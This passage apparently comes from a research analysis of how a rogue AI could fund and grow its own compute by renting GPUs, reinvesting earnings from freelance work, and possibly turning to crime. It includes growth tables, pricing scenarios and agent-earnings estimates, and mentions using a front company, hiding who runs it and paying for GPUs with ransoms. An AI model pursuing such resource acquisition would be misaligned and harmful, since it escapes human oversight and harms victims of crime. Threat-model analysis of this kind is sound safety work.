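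### Starting small and reinvesting

An AI that can't afford 5,000 GPUs now might still reach that number by spending its profits on more compute. Suppose that each dollar of rent brings in *r* dollars over the month, and that the AI spends all of it on rent for the next month. If the price of compute doesn't change, then

GPUs after *t* months = starting number × *r*^*t*

With a return of $1.50, the number of GPUs grows by half every month. An AI that starts with eight GPUs reaches 64 in about five months and 5,000 in about 16. The table gives the time from eight GPUs to each larger size for different returns.

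| Monthly return per dollar of rent | To 64 GPUs | To 160 | To 5,000 | To 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 22 months | 31 months | 68 months | 84 months |
| $1.25 | 9 months | 13 months | 29 months | 36 months |
| $1.50 | 5 months | 7 months | 16 months | 20 months |
| $2.00 | 3 months | 4 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| $5.00 | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months | 5 months |

An AI that earns less than $1 for each dollar it spends on compute never starts to grow. If it earned 90 cents per dollar, an AI with one eight-GPU server and no savings couldn't pay for a whole server in the second month.

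On these assumptions, money is the binding constraint at first. An AI with a return of $1.50 can't afford more than 64 GPUs until its sixth month, and up to that size it can usually find someone who will rent to it. After that, sellers become harder to find, and this happens sooner when the market is tight. People who disagree about which constraint binds may be thinking about different stages of the AI's growth.

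An AI that reaches the limit on access starts to save money. If it got stuck at 64 GPUs, it would earn $165,000 a month and spend $110,000. After a year, it would have about $659,000, enough for the advance payment on a one-year contract for another 128 GPUs. Its front company would also have a record of a year of prompt payments, which might reassure a cautious seller. Waiting could therefore help the AI get more GPUs, although it would give people more time to notice it.

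The price of compute affects how fast a rogue AI can grow as well as how large it starts. A return of $1.50 per dollar spent, at $2.35 per GPU-hour, means that each GPU earns about $3.53 an hour. If the AI earned the same amount but paid $2.95, the H100 price on 28 November, its return would fall to $1.20 and it would need almost a year to reach 64 GPUs. At $3.53, the median advertised on-demand price in mid-October, it would only break even. At the October 2025 contract price of $1.70, its return would be about $2.07, and it could reach 5,000 GPUs in about nine months. In a slack market, a rogue AI would therefore grow faster and have a better chance of finding sellers.

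Advance payments slow growth. Under a one-year contract with a quarter paid upfront, each new GPU costs three months' rent in advance, plus a first monthly payment of three-quarters of the normal rent. An AI that earns 1.5 months' rent per GPU each month has 0.75 left after paying for the GPUs it already has. It therefore grows by 20% a month, compared with 50% if there were no advance, and needs more than 11 months to go from eight GPUs to 64. Short rentals without an advance would allow faster growth if they were available at the same price.

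The formula assumes a constant return, which is fair for the first few doublings at most. If an AI began by renting one server and its compute spending grew 50% a month, it would match Anthropic's $3.1 billion monthly payment to SpaceX after about 30 months. No seller could supply GPUs at that rate without raising prices, and the AI would run out of well-paid work long before then.

### What AI agents can earn

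There is little evidence about the real value of *r*. The blog-writing agent in Qu and colleagues' paper earned about $1.19 an hour. If it had needed a whole H100 at $2.35 an hour, it would have earned about 51 cents per dollar spent on compute, and would have had to roughly double its income to cover the rental.

The agent might have survived on a cheaper model. Qu and colleagues cite a figure of about $1 an hour for running MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, in some configurations. At that cost, the agent would have had a return of about $1.19, before paying for anything else it used. This estimate relies on one person's success story and one developer's favourable figure, but it suggests that a modest income can support a small model even when it couldn't support a large one.

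Agents have since become much better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent does a freelance project at least as well as a human professional. The best score in October 2025 was 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Agents on the index are given their projects, though, whereas a freelancer has to find clients, persuade them, agree a price and get paid. If a typical project pays $500 (an invented figure) and clients pay only for satisfactory work, an agent with a success rate of 41.3% would earn an average of about $207 per attempt. To earn $1.50 for each dollar spent renting one eight-GPU server, it would have to attempt about 100 projects a month, compared with more than 1,600 at the 2025 success rate. But an unknown freelancer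 that did unsatisfactory work for 59 of its first 100 clients would have trouble finding another 100.

Finding enough work gets harder as the AI grows. On the same assumptions, an AI with 160 GPUs would need about 2,000 projects a month, and one with 5,000 would need more than 62,000. A growing AI would have to lower its prices, take worse jobs or move into other kinds of business, and *r* would fall.

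The index also leaves out the agent's costs. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent can finish a job and still lose money because it used so many tokens. They call for tests that measure revenue and cost together. An agent that tries each project ten times might succeed more often and score higher on the index, but make less profit.

Competition is another problem. Fable 5.2 is for sale, so a client who knows it can do a $500 job may use it directly instead of hiring a freelancer. A rogue AI would probably run a weaker model and pay more for its compute. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices in 2026 to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that AI companies' costs increasingly exceeded what they could charge. Those companies can cover their losses with investors' money for years, but a rogue AI with a return below $1 would have to rely on its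 savings.

SemiAnalysis claims that AI tools return five to ten times their cost. An AI that earned $5 for every dollar it spent could go from eight GPUs to 5,000 in four months, but the claim is about what the tools are worth to businesses that use them, which already have customers, staff and something to sell. The seller of the tokens receives only their price. To get the rest of the value, a rogue AI would have to own such a business, deal with the usual difficulties of running it and hide who was in charge.

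Judging by the returns people can observe, an AI could therefore grow through legal work only if it kept its costs very low or was unusually good at business. Claude Opus 4.7 made no money in four attempts, which is a further reason for doubt, although Fable 5.2 might do better.

Crime could bring in larger sums. A single ransom of $5 million, which Rohlf gives as the average for 2024, would rent 64 H100s for almost four years at $2.35 per GPU-hour. It would rent 5,000 for only about 18 days, if anyone would agree to such a short contract, so keeping them would take another ransom of that size every two or three weeks.
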